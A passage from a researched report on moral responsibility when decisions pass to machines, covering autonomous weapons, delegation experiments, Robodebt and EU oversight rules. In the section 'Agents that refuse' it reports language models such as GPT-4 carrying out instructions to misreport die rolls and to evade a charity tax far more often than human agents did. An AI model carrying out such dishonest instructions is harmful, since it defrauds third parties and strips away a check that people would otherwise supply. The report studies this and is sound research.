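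His main example, which Vallor also uses, comes from the My Lai massacre. On 16 March 1968, American soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people in and around the Vietnamese hamlet. Warrant Officer Hugh Thompson, who was there with a helicopter crew, tried to stop the massacre and landed between the advancing troops and the fleeing villagers. Hovd points out that Thompson grew up in Georgia in a family that valued integrity and denounced racism, and had been a Boy Scout and active in his church. Hovd adds that most soldiers see too little combat to form any habits from it, and that if only war taught people how to judge war, the US Congress would be unfit to oversee the army.

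These arguments succeed against the claim that soldiers learn moral skill only in combat. They don't refute a weaker version of Vallor's theory, because a good upbringing can make someone brave and compassionate without teaching them to tell a surrender from a trick. My Lai is a problem for both theories, because the killers were in the same war as Thompson and many of them presumably also had families and churches. Neither combat nor upbringing, then, reliably produces people like him.

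Hovd still finds the idea of deskilling useful, but he looks for the cause in institutions. In 1967 American college basketball banned dunking, allegedly because Lew Alcindor was so dominant. Such a rule change can make a player worse at the game without changing his body or technique. Hovd thinks a new weapon can deskill an officer in the same way. No soldier can defend a country alone, so what counts as acting well depends on the army's roles, rules and equipment. Following Thomas Aquinas, he argues that even obedience requires judgement, because a soldier has to consider whether an order serves the common good.

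Autonomous weapons could change an officer's job by changing the scale of an army's actions. Hovd quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observes that an army could do a million times more killing by buying a million times more weapons, since none of them needs its own human supervisor. Hovd sees a precedent in American drone strikes, which made air power cheaper and kept pilots out of danger. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser under President Obama, argued that drones were not unlawful in themselves and that the United States had targeted enemy leaders from the air since the Second World War. Hovd replies that this ignores scale, including what it is like for civilians to live with armed aircraft constantly overhead. An operator could judge every strike correctly without knowing the strikes' total effect. Hovd therefore thinks deskilling is more likely among military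 leaders than among operators.

"Deskilling" is a slightly odd name for this, since the leaders haven't lost an ability they used to have. The drone programme also doesn't prove that they failed to notice the scale, because they may have noticed it and judged it justified. But Hovd has identified a kind of failure that even excellent operators couldn't prevent.

### Training people or redesigning command

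If Vallor is right, armies should preserve opportunities to practise. Officers who supervise autonomous weapons could spend part of their careers in posts where they identify targets themselves, and review each strike afterwards with someone who knows what happened on the ground. If Hovd is right, armies should make someone responsible for tracking all the strikes together and give that person the power to halt them. They should also give the figures to civilian overseers.

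The two remedies also depend on each other. Suppose an officer supervises 40 weapons, and each requests approval for a strike every ten minutes. She has 15 seconds for each request, so even the best training would do her little good. With four weapons she would have two and a half minutes, and her ability to recognise a surrender would start to matter. *Rituals and Machines* warns that treating deskilling as an individual's problem puts too much blame on people who often can't choose how they use technology. It adds that designers have less power to reshape human practices than people tend to assume.

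Vallor says most modern professional armies have a rich tradition of teaching virtue, especially to officers, but she thinks words like "courage" remain slogans without experience of war. Hovd doubts that the time soldiers get to reflect on their obligations could create virtues from nothing, so he thinks military teaching has to build on the character recruits bring. He supports this with philosophical argument and Thompson's biography, but doesn't measure how soldiers behave after a course.

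The two theories suggest different ways to teach cadets. An instructor who accepts Vallor's theory might play them a long surveillance recording and see who notices, without prompting, that the lookout is a child. One who accepts Hovd's might hand out a year of strike reports, each describing a lawful attack, and ask the cadets at what point they would have objected and to whom. Hovd's lesson is probably easier to teach well in a classroom, because senior commanders also encounter the problem of scale mostly on paper.

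### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

An army that keeps people in control may be at a disadvantage against one that doesn't. Sparrow predicted that once one country could use weapons without human oversight, the others would have a powerful incentive to do the same. This competitive pressure is a reason to want a treaty. Existing humanitarian law already requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. For more than a decade, governments have discussed specific rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

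The convention's review conference, held every five years, met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. A group of government experts had already drafted "elements for an instrument", and campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed opening negotiations. But the convention works by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) noted. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

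On 21 November the conference agreed that the experts would spend two more years "elaborating" an instrument. They will also recommend whether it should be legally binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". A month earlier, 163 states had backed negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly.

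The International Committee of the Red Cross wants countries to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons would prevent many of the cases in which a commander has no reasons to give a victim's family. It would do little about the problem Hovd describes unless the restrictions also limited how many weapons an army could use at once, because the army could still buy many predictable ones.

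## Experiments in which people may hand a moral choice to a machine

People often delegate a decision because they would rather not make it themselves. Economists and psychologists study this motive by giving volunteers a choice that affects other people or tempts them to lie, and letting them pass it to someone else. Recent experiments have let them pass it to a machine. Many do, and some then behave worse than they would have on their own.

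### Lying about a die

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues asked Americans to report ten die rolls. They paid one cent per point reported, so a reported 6 earned six cents. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35. Reporting honestly earned 35 cents, and reporting a 6 every time earned 60.

In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had to let a simple program do it. Those who used the program instructed it in one of three ways:

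| Who reports | What the person does | Share of people who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Enters each roll | About 95% |
| Program with rules | States which number to report for each face of the die | About 75% |
| Program with training data | Picks an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest set of examples | About 50% |
| Program with a goal | Sets a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

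In a second experiment with 801 people, those offered a program could choose whether to use it. About half did, and they were honest at almost the same rates as before. Köbis and colleagues had expected more people to delegate when they could use training data or the dial, but the type of program made no difference to how many did. So the dial seems to have changed what ordinary users asked for, rather than attracting people who were looking for a way to cheat.

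Confusion about the dial may explain some of the dishonesty. The dial had seven positions, and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would have counted as dishonest six times out of seven, which is close to the observed rate. But confusion can't explain most of the full cheating. Between a third and a half of the people who cheated turned the dial all the way to profit, while random settings would have put only a sixth of them there. The main results also held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the reported numbers.

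### Why a vague instruction is easier to give

Köbis and colleagues think people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves, or be seen by others, as dishonest. They call this the moral cost of cheating. Someone who writes rules for the program has to spell out the lie, for example by telling it to report a 6 whenever the die shows a 1. Someone who turns a dial towards profit doesn't have to mention a false number, because the program works out which rolls to misreport. He can think of himself as having asked for a good result.

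Something similar may happen in business. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, describes a ride-sharing app whose pricing algorithm encouraged drivers to move elsewhere, creating an artificial shortage that raised fares. A vague instruction to increase profit was enough, so probably nobody at the company told the algorithm to mislead anyone.

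The results only partly fit this explanation. Köbis and colleagues correctly predicted that people would cheat more with training data and the dial than with rules. But they didn't expect honesty to fall from 95 to 75 per cent when people wrote rules. Vagueness can't explain that fall, because the rules were completely explicit. Perhaps people were more willing to cheat simply because something else would make the false report.

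In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words, once for a human agent and once for a language model. Although they could be as vague as they liked, only about a quarter of the instructions asked for any cheating, roughly the same share as with rules. They also asked for no more cheating from the model than from the person. Perhaps writing a sentence makes people think about what they are requesting, whereas a dial offers them a dishonest option that somebody else has prepared. Köbis and colleagues also asked participants about guilt and responsibility, but the answers had no clear interpretation. They therefore infer how uncomfortable people feel about cheating from behaviour and haven't measured it directly.

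### Agents that refuse

Köbis and colleagues then gave the written instructions to 975 people, who could earn a bonus by following them, and to the language model GPT-4. When told to cheat fully, 42 per cent of the human agents complied, compared with 93 per cent of the machine agents.

In a second task, closer to ordinary life, people earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, knowing that a 35 per cent tax would go to the Red Cross. When told to declare nothing, 26 per cent of human agents complied, compared with 61 per cent of machine agents. People also intended machine agents to declare slightly less of their income than human agents, 82.9 per cent compared with 85.0 per cent.

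A dishonest manager with human staff has to find someone willing to go along with her, and in these experiments most people were unwilling. When she replaces her staff with software, she loses people who might have refused. Dishonesty could then increase even if managers asked for no more of it than before.

Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity had little effect on the three newer models they tested, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. The most effective warning was "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances", placed at the end of the user's message. A developer can't write such a sentence for every kind of cheating, and a user who wants to cheat has no reason to add one. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, so the compliance rates may not hold for current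 systems.

### A choice between two charities

*Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports two experiments from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology with a total of 5,639 participants, none of whom could profit from delegating. Each participant could choose between two real donations. Five dollars would buy a mosquito net for one child, and seven dollars would buy vitamin A supplements for seven children. Both reduce young children's risk of death. If a participant did nothing for 20 seconds, the money went to the net. The researchers carried out the decisions of about one participant in ten.

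Before choosing, half the participants could hand the decision to another participant, and the other half could hand it to an AI. They learned nothing about how either would decide, and they knew they would never find out which child or children got the money. Those who delegated did so before any machine had recommended anything, so this is not automation bias.

The first experiment had 800 participants, mostly students. When the delegate was an AI, 17 per cent delegated the decision, compared with 6.75 per cent when it was a person. Describing the choice as which donation to destroy made no significant difference. The second experiment used much larger samples of Germans and Americans, chosen to match their populations in age and gender, and 27.8 per cent delegated to an AI and 18.32 per cent to a person. The gap was about ten percentage points in both experiments, but a large majority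 kept the decision in every condition.

Part of the second experiment was hypothetical. Comparing it with the real version gives the best evidence about motives:

| Delegate | Hypothetical choice | Real choice |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 25.92% delegated | 29.74% delegated |
| Another person | 20.67% delegated | 15.93% delegated |

Real consequences made people more willing to delegate to a machine and less willing to delegate to a person. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people who could delegate to another person think "if a human decides, it should be me". They suggest that an AI seems like a different procedure, so people can see using it as a sensible choice of method rather than as avoiding a duty.

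People who delegated also felt less responsible, by an average of 0.76 points on a five-point scale, and the difference was 0.24 points larger when the delegate was an AI. Delegating may have caused this, but people who already felt less responsible may have been more willing to delegate. In both experiments, people who found the choice very difficult delegated more than twice as often as those who found it very easy, so the people who delegated probably weren't indifferent to the children.

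### Believing that the machine knows better

In the first experiment, 44 per cent of people who delegated to the AI wrote that they did so because it would make a better decision, while only about 4 per cent of those who delegated to a person gave that reason. Among those who delegated to a person, 44 per cent said they wanted to hand over responsibility, compared with 19 per cent of those who delegated to the AI.

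The participants had no evidence that the AI would decide better. Hüholt and Szech had trained it on the choices of participants who had kept the decision, so it imitated people much like those the other participants could have asked. It was even less of a moral expert than Adam's app, which imitated ethicists.

Hüholt and Szech think that some participants talked themselves into trusting AI. In the second experiment, everyone rated AI's ability to make such decisions on a five-point scale. Among people who could delegate to an AI, the average rating was 2.63 when the choice was hypothetical and 2.81 when it was real. Among people who could delegate only to another person, it was 2.47 in both cases. The researchers assigned people to these groups at random, so existing opinions about AI are unlikely to explain the pattern. It looks like self-deception, because ratings rose only when people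 could hand a real choice to an AI, which is when trusting it was convenient.

The rise is small, though, and even 2.81 is below the middle of the scale. Most participants therefore became slightly less sceptical of machines' moral decisions without becoming convinced that they are good. A minority may have needed only that small an excuse to hand over the choice. Genuine trust in AI probably also explains part of the ten-point gap.

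It is also debatable whether delegating was wrong here. Both charities were excellent, and someone who can't decide between them may reasonably let another procedure choose. But these participants could only give the decision away, which by Sliwa's distinction is different from asking for advice. Those who did so also avoided learning what had happened.

### Keeping more of ten dollars

*Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, a 2025 preprint by the legal scholars Tontrup and Sprigman, reports another experiment on selfishness. It used the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money, here $10, and the other has to accept the result. Participants could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a code needed for payment. About 35 per cent chose this option, although it made the experiment take much longer.

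Participants who involved ChatGPT gave away significantly less. To test whether it mattered that an AI handled the transfer, Tontrup and Sprigman had another group use an ordinary computer program that followed the same steps. They conclude that people passed some of their moral responsibility to the AI. Participants who considered the AI more responsible for the transfer were more likely to involve it.

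Participants who were generally generous were more likely to involve the AI than selfish ones. Tontrup and Sprigman argue that generous people feel worse about keeping the money, so they gain more from sharing the responsibility. This result is a reason to doubt that good character will protect people from the temptation to delegate.

*When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026), a report from the German research centre RC Trust, describes the first results of a study by Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis. Delegating to AI increased generous choices in the same game, the dictator game, but reduced cooperation in three other games, including the prisoner's dilemma. The dictator game results may differ from the other experiment's because these participants instructed the AI on how to behave, whereas ChatGPT handled the payment in the other experiment. Until the full results are available,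 it is too early to say that delegating to AI generally makes people more selfish, though there is stronger evidence that particular ways of delegating do.

### Where the blame goes

People delegated moral choices to one another long before language models existed. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three experiments in which people repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Both people can feel less responsible under this arrangement, the one hiring because the agent made the choice and the agent because he was only doing his job.

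Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested whether other people accept such excuses. In groups of four, the first player could divide 20 points equally, or give nine each to himself and a second player and one each to the other two. He could also let the second player decide. Afterwards, one of the other two could give up a point to take up to seven points from the rest of the group.

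When the first player delegated and the second chose the unfair division, the receivers punished mainly the second player and hardly punished the first. First players delegated three times as often when punishment was possible, which suggests they expected this. When they could delegate only to a die, doing so reduced the blame on them, but less than delegating to a person did. Over ten rounds, receivers continued to spare the player who had delegated, and the number of players who delegated rose.

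An AI could resemble either the second player or the die. Hüholt and Szech cite a 2021 experiment by Feier and colleagues in which people who delegated a task to a machine were punished less for a bad outcome than people who delegated it to a person. But *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found a slight difference in the other direction for advice. When someone followed selfish advice, people assigned more of the responsibility to a human adviser (an average score of 37.8) than to an AI (35.7).

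Both results could be right, because a person who follows advice still makes the decision. A benefit official who says "the system recommended it" may therefore get less sympathy than a department that says "the system decided". If so, a department that wants to avoid blame has a reason to remove its officials from the process, unless a tribunal insists on questioning someone.

### What people say they want

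In surveys, people are much less enthusiastic about handing decisions to machines. In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) collected about 1,000 responses on 100 tasks, from cleaning the house to diagnosing cancer. Respondents chose one of four levels of AI involvement, from 1 (none) to 4 (full automation). Most preferred a person to lead with some help from AI, and on average they didn't favour full automation for any task. Serving on a jury scored 1.4 and judging a defendant's risk of reoffending scored 1.8, while scheduling a business meeting scored 3.

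The respondents were describing AI as it was before ChatGPT, and each task's average rested on only four or five answers. The reasons behind their answers may be less dated. Willingness to delegate rose most clearly with trust in the machine's ability. Respondents' ratings of whether somebody needed to be held accountable for mistakes had no statistically significant relation to their willingness to delegate after Lubars and Tan corrected for the number of comparisons. Many respondents apparently wanted to keep tasks that they thought a machine would do badly. Engin and colleagues want people to keep some decisions even if a machine would make them well, and there is little sign in this survey that the public agrees.

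Psychologists have found stronger objections to machines making moral decisions. According to Hüholt and Szech, Bigman and Gray (2018) found widespread aversion to this in driving, law, medicine and the military, even when the decisions turned out well.

The surveys contradict the experiments less than it seems. Survey respondents say whether machines should decide in general, while participants in the Karlsruhe experiments faced a hard choice that they could avoid making. Even then, more than 70 per cent decided for themselves. After the later die-roll and tax experiments, 74 per cent of participants, including most of those who had cheated, said they would rather do the task themselves in future. People who delegate are usually a minority, but in a large organisation they could still hand over thousands of decisions.

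### Small stakes and one-off choices

In the die-roll experiments, a participant could gain at most 25 cents by cheating. A company director who sets a pricing program's goal might gain millions, but she could also go to prison, so it is hard to say whether she would cheat more or less. Cheating in the die-roll task does predict some behaviour outside the laboratory, such as fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices. The charity choice had serious consequences for the children, but the participants had never met them and had no special duty towards them, unlike a judge with a defendant or a son with his father.

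Most participants came from paid online panels or universities. A panel that matches a country's age and gender mix still doesn't represent judges or benefit officials, who are professionally trained and watched by colleagues. No participant had to defend a decision to anyone who could overrule it. Hüholt and Szech suggest testing what happens when outcomes can be traced explicitly to the person who delegated. This would be the most useful next experiment for anyone designing human oversight, because it would show how tempted people still are to delegate when they are accountable.

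Single choices are also weak evidence about habits. Bartling and Fischbacher's players delegated more as they gained experience, and Terrucha and Köbis found that people were more likely to delegate again after delegating had earned them money. Both findings suggest that practice could make the problem worse, but neither study tested Vallor's fear of moral deskilling.

### What to teach and what to redesign

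Fixing the dial is a job for designers. When Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned people to use it, honesty was 80 percentage points lower than when people reported for themselves. A course would have to be extraordinarily effective to close that gap. A benefit office's software might, for example, have a slider running from "accuracy" to "savings". A manager who moves it halfway may cut off people who are entitled to payments without thinking about any of them. The designers could remove the slider and make her write the rule that stops a payment, or show her, before she confirms the setting, which current claimants would lose money. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding controls that let people claim ignorance of what the machine will do, and always giving people the option not to delegate, perhaps as the default.

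Hüholt's doctoral dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains* (2026), describes experiments in which people saw an AI's decision and could then open an explanation. Most did, but people who wanted to protect their existing views were less likely to look, particularly when the AI's decision conflicted with their own judgement. An optional explanation may therefore miss some of the people who most need to read it. To reach them, the explanation would have to appear without their asking for it.

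Training the manager is no substitute for a clerk who would refuse to carry out her dishonest order. Someone has to build refusal into the software or keep a person in the process who is free to say no.

A lesson is more likely to change the belief that the machine knows better. A teacher could run the charity choice in class and ask those who delegated how they knew the AI would decide well. They would have no answer, because nobody had told them anything about it. The teacher could then reveal that the AI copied people like them. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) concludes that people need ethical as well as digital literacy to deal with moral advice from chatbots. The Karlsruhe results support this, since a student could understand how a neural network learns and still use one to avoid a choice that upsets her.

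Students could also practise turning vague instructions into explicit ones. Given a die and the instruction "maximise profit", they would have to write down what the program should report for each face, and would see that this means telling it to lie. The same exercise would work with the benefit slider or with a request to a chatbot to "improve" an essay. It trains people to notice what they are asking for, but noticing is only the first of Rest's four parts of moral action. About a quarter of the people who wrote out the rules for the die cheated anyway, although they almost certainly noticed they were doing so.

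## Robodebt and the official who is accountable on paper

Unlike the volunteers in those experiments, the people behind Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments, had to defend their choices to others, at least on paper. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used software to tell hundreds of thousands of people that they had been overpaid, based on a calculation that was unlawful and often wrong. Public officials ran the scheme and elected ministers approved it, so it met most of the conditions in the democratic case for public office.

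The former judge Catherine Holmes later led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an inquiry with the power to compel witnesses. Its *Report* (2023) makes 57 recommendations. In her overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes calls Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

### How averaging invented a debt

In Australia, a person's benefit depends on what they earn each fortnight. People on benefit declared their earnings to the Department of Human Services (DHS), which ran the welfare agency Centrelink. Employers reported each worker's pay to the tax office, but only had to give a total for the financial year. Robodebt's software compared the two records. If they differed and the person didn't explain why, it usually spread the employer's total evenly over the period the employer had given, and treated the result as the person's fortnightly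 income.

The following example uses simplified rates. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and spends the next 13 fortnights on benefit with no earnings. She declares all of this correctly. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which the software spreads over 26 fortnights at A$1,000 each. If benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the software concludes that in every fortnight on benefit she received too much by

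0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450.

Over 13 fortnights that comes to A$5,850. DHS could also add a 10 per cent penalty, which it called a "recovery fee". That would bring the bill to A$6,435, although she owes nothing.

Another claimant earns A$1,000 every fortnight of the year, claims benefit for the second half, and declares no earnings. His employer also reports A$26,000, but he really was overpaid A$5,850. The two annual totals are identical, so better software could not have told the claimants apart from that figure. Somebody had to find out what each had earned in each fortnight.

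Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, analysed income averaging for the royal commission. He wrote in The Conversation (*Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*) that the method assumed people on benefit had steady earnings all year. Students are particularly unlikely to have steady earnings, because the academic year and the tax year start at different times. Whiteford had warned about averaging in 2017, and told ANU Reporter (*Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*) that he had thought at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

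### The checks that DHS removed

DHS had compared its records with the tax office's for years before Robodebt, but a mismatch only started an inquiry. Each year, staff chose about 20,000 of the most suspicious files. An officer read each file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for more precise figures. Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, part of a Senate committee's report, describes the same practice.

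Under Robodebt, the person accused had to do this work. DHS asked people to account for earnings from as long as five years before, although its own website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business. DHS staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Many letters went to old addresses. If a person did not respond, or left gaps, the system used averaged income instead, as staff of the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about government departments, accurately described in 2017.

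In September 2016 DHS went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files its officers used to review in a year. By late January 2017 it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the royal commission's finding that "there was no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts."

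### Nearly five years of warnings

People warned about the scheme before it existed. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, reports that a DHS assistant director, Tenille Collins, was already uneasy in 2014 about putting the proposal forward untested. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a lobby group's selection of passages, includes the results of the pilot and a worker's complaint that staff could not check the software. Together with Holmes's overview, it gives the following sequence:

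| When | Who warned, and about what | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which sets welfare policy, doubted that averaging fitted the law | The proposal that reached Cabinet in March 2015 left out averaging and said no new legislation was needed |
| 2015 | The pilot suggested that 60% of reviews would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate | DHS launched the online system in 2016 without properly evaluating the pilot |
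| January 2017 | A Centrelink worker told a journalist that the software produced wrong debts and that staff could not check them against evidence people had already supplied | A media statement called the claims incorrect, although DHS later added a manual check |
| From 2017 | Tribunal members cancelled debts because averaging alone could not prove them | DHS corrected those cases and went on averaging |
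| August 2018 | Outside solicitors wrote in draft advice that averaging was not permissible | Nobody had the advice finalised or acted on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence | In November the government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone |

In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* reports that the scheme affected more than 440,000 people. The royal commission knew of people who had died by suicide after DHS raised debts against them.

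Victims received A$112 million in an initial class action settlement. After the royal commission uncovered new evidence, they negotiated another A$475 million, which a Federal Court judge approved in June 2026. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, lists a "fiasco in public administration" among the subjects of the case. The victims' lawyers expected to start paying out before the end of 2026, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. Total redress comes to about A$2.4 billion, while ministers had expected the wider package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion.

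### Why accountable people let it stand

A school pupil could have checked Robodebt's arithmetic, and the lawyers at DSS saw the legal problem at once. It was therefore not a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, where nobody could have foreseen what the machine would do. *The accountability vacuum*, an essay on AI agents by Medsker and Virmani (2026), attributes accountability failures to spread-out causes, machines that act too fast for people to intervene, and gaps in the law. Robodebt had the first two, although its software was far simpler than an AI agent. There was no gap in the law, which already defined fortnightly income as what a person earned in that fortnight.

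Some officials hid what they knew. Holmes referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission. Its March report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), concludes that two of them engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, intentionally misled DSS officers in 2015 by telling them that the scheme would not involve averaging, and that Serena Wilson, a senior official at DSS, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four and did not refer anyone for prosecution, partly because key admissions to its investigators could not be used in a criminal trial.

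Deception doesn't explain why everyone else let the scheme through. Under Cabinet rules, a minister takes full responsibility for the accuracy of what goes to Cabinet in his name. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed a document that said the scheme would need new legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later said it would not. The anti-corruption commission accepted that he had relied on his officials and on a briefing from the finance department. The scheme was one of 51 proposals in his portfolio's budget submission, and nobody expected him to examine each one as an expert would.

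That is a reasonable defence against a charge of corruption. It also means that the person who answered for the proposal could not tell for himself whether it was true. He depended on DSS, and DSS depended on what DHS told it about averaging. In 2017 the Ombudsman relied on both departments when he reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers then cited his report to critics as proof that the scheme was lawful. Each could point to somebody else's assurance, but none of those assurances was based on working through a case like the woman's.

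Other people knew enough to object but had reason to keep quiet. DHS executives measured success by the number of reviews and the money saved. The royal commission found that the department's chief lawyer knew executives didn't want independent advice, so she did not tell them to get it. The anti-corruption commission later found that she had not acted corruptly. Tomašev and colleagues describe a similar danger using an aviation term, the authority gradient. When a captain has far more authority than a co-pilot, the co-pilot may not mention a mistake he has seen. The gradient was also steep for an officer who had orders to send people back to the website.

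The scheme survived its legal challenges because each one affected only the person who brought it. Whenever a tribunal member cancelled a debt, DHS complied with the ruling but kept using the same method. The rulings weren't published, so other people with averaged debts couldn't cite them. When Madeleine Masterton took her debt to the Federal Court in 2019, DHS recalculated it as zero in the hope of ending the case before a judge could rule. People had a right to contest a decision before a human being, and it helped those who used it, but the scheme could continue as long as most people didn't.

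### Overseers who cannot oversee

Critics of automation often respond to a case like this by asking for a human in the loop, a person who checks or approves what the software does. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* thought this was basically the royal commission's key message. Ben Green, an American researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks human oversight can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for it and made two objections. First, the evidence suggests that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect, such as spotting an algorithm's errors. Second, having a person there makes the system look safe, so agencies adopt flawed software and its makers escape scrutiny.

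Robodebt is weak evidence for Green's first objection. An officer who telephoned the woman's employer would have found out within minutes that she owed nothing, and DHS officers had been making such enquiries for years. The difficulty was the number of cases. If a proper review took two hours, 20,000 a week would have needed more than a thousand full-time officers. The promised savings depended on not employing them, although DHS eventually had to hire many temporary staff to deal with enquiries. If DHS had kept its volume and had 50 officers approve the debts, each officer would have had less than six minutes per debt, and Green's objection would have applied in full.

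Green's second objection fits Robodebt well, although the overseer who made the scheme look safe was the Ombudsman rather than a clerk. This is a problem for Green's own remedy, which also relies on institutional review. He wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, and he wants the public to be able to review and reject the proposal. That would have forced DHS to publish its pilot. But Robodebt did go through review by Cabinet and the Ombudsman's office, and officials got it through by leaving out information. Institutional review needs someone who can demand the underlying documents. Holmes therefore recommended a legal duty on department heads and their staff to help the Ombudsman.

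In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish explains the term that Yeung applied to people who oversee algorithms. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In the same way, a human operator who takes the blame protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which automation had given them little chance to practise. Public discussion then concentrated on the pilots' mistakes.

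Junior Centrelink staff mostly escaped blame for Robodebt, contrary to what her idea predicts, perhaps because DHS had removed them so thoroughly that there was nobody at a screen to accuse. DHS had also given the job of checking the software's output to the person who received the letter. When the Ombudsman asked again about averaging in 2018, officials said they used it only when people had not taken the opportunity to provide information. By that reasoning, the woman in the example would have been at fault for not finding an old payslip. In some laboratory experiments, people who delegated a decision were blamed less for it, and here the department passed both the work and the blame to the people it was accusing. Those who designed the scheme faced lighter consequences. Cassandra Goldie, who heads a welfare organisation, complained in 2025 that nobody had held them accountable.

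Designers can decide in advance where blame will fall. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* uses the term "ethics sinks" for arrangements in which responsibility disappears, and argues that they result from how people design software and institutions. The missing telephone number is a good example. The paper also says that staff who work with a system should be able to verify that it works correctly. The Centrelink worker who spoke to the journalist said DHS staff were forbidden to do this.

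In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, officials did review cases. The tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and often demanded back a whole year's benefit or more over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. A parliamentary committee called this an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the tax authority's risk model, which used nationality as a factor. Officials manually reviewed the applications with the highest risk scores, but they couldn't see why an application had scored highly, so they could have nothing specific to check. The software caused only part of the harm. Officials chose the all-or-nothing repayment rule, which the highest administrative court upheld until 2019, and even a careful reviewer who applied it would have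 ruined families.

### What EU law requires of an overseer

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, tries to make oversight more than a signature. It applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, which include AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. Article 14 requires the makers of such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to:

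- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override its output;
- stop it.

Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. This would rule out an arrangement like the one the Centrelink worker described, because an overseer who is not allowed to look at existing evidence has no real authority over the result. The article is less specific about workload, so an agency could argue that six minutes per debt is enough support, and a court would have to decide. The requirement to remain aware of automation bias is weaker still, because someone can know about a bias and still have it.

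These duties do not yet apply. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an amending law known as the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for uses such as welfare, policing and recruitment now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

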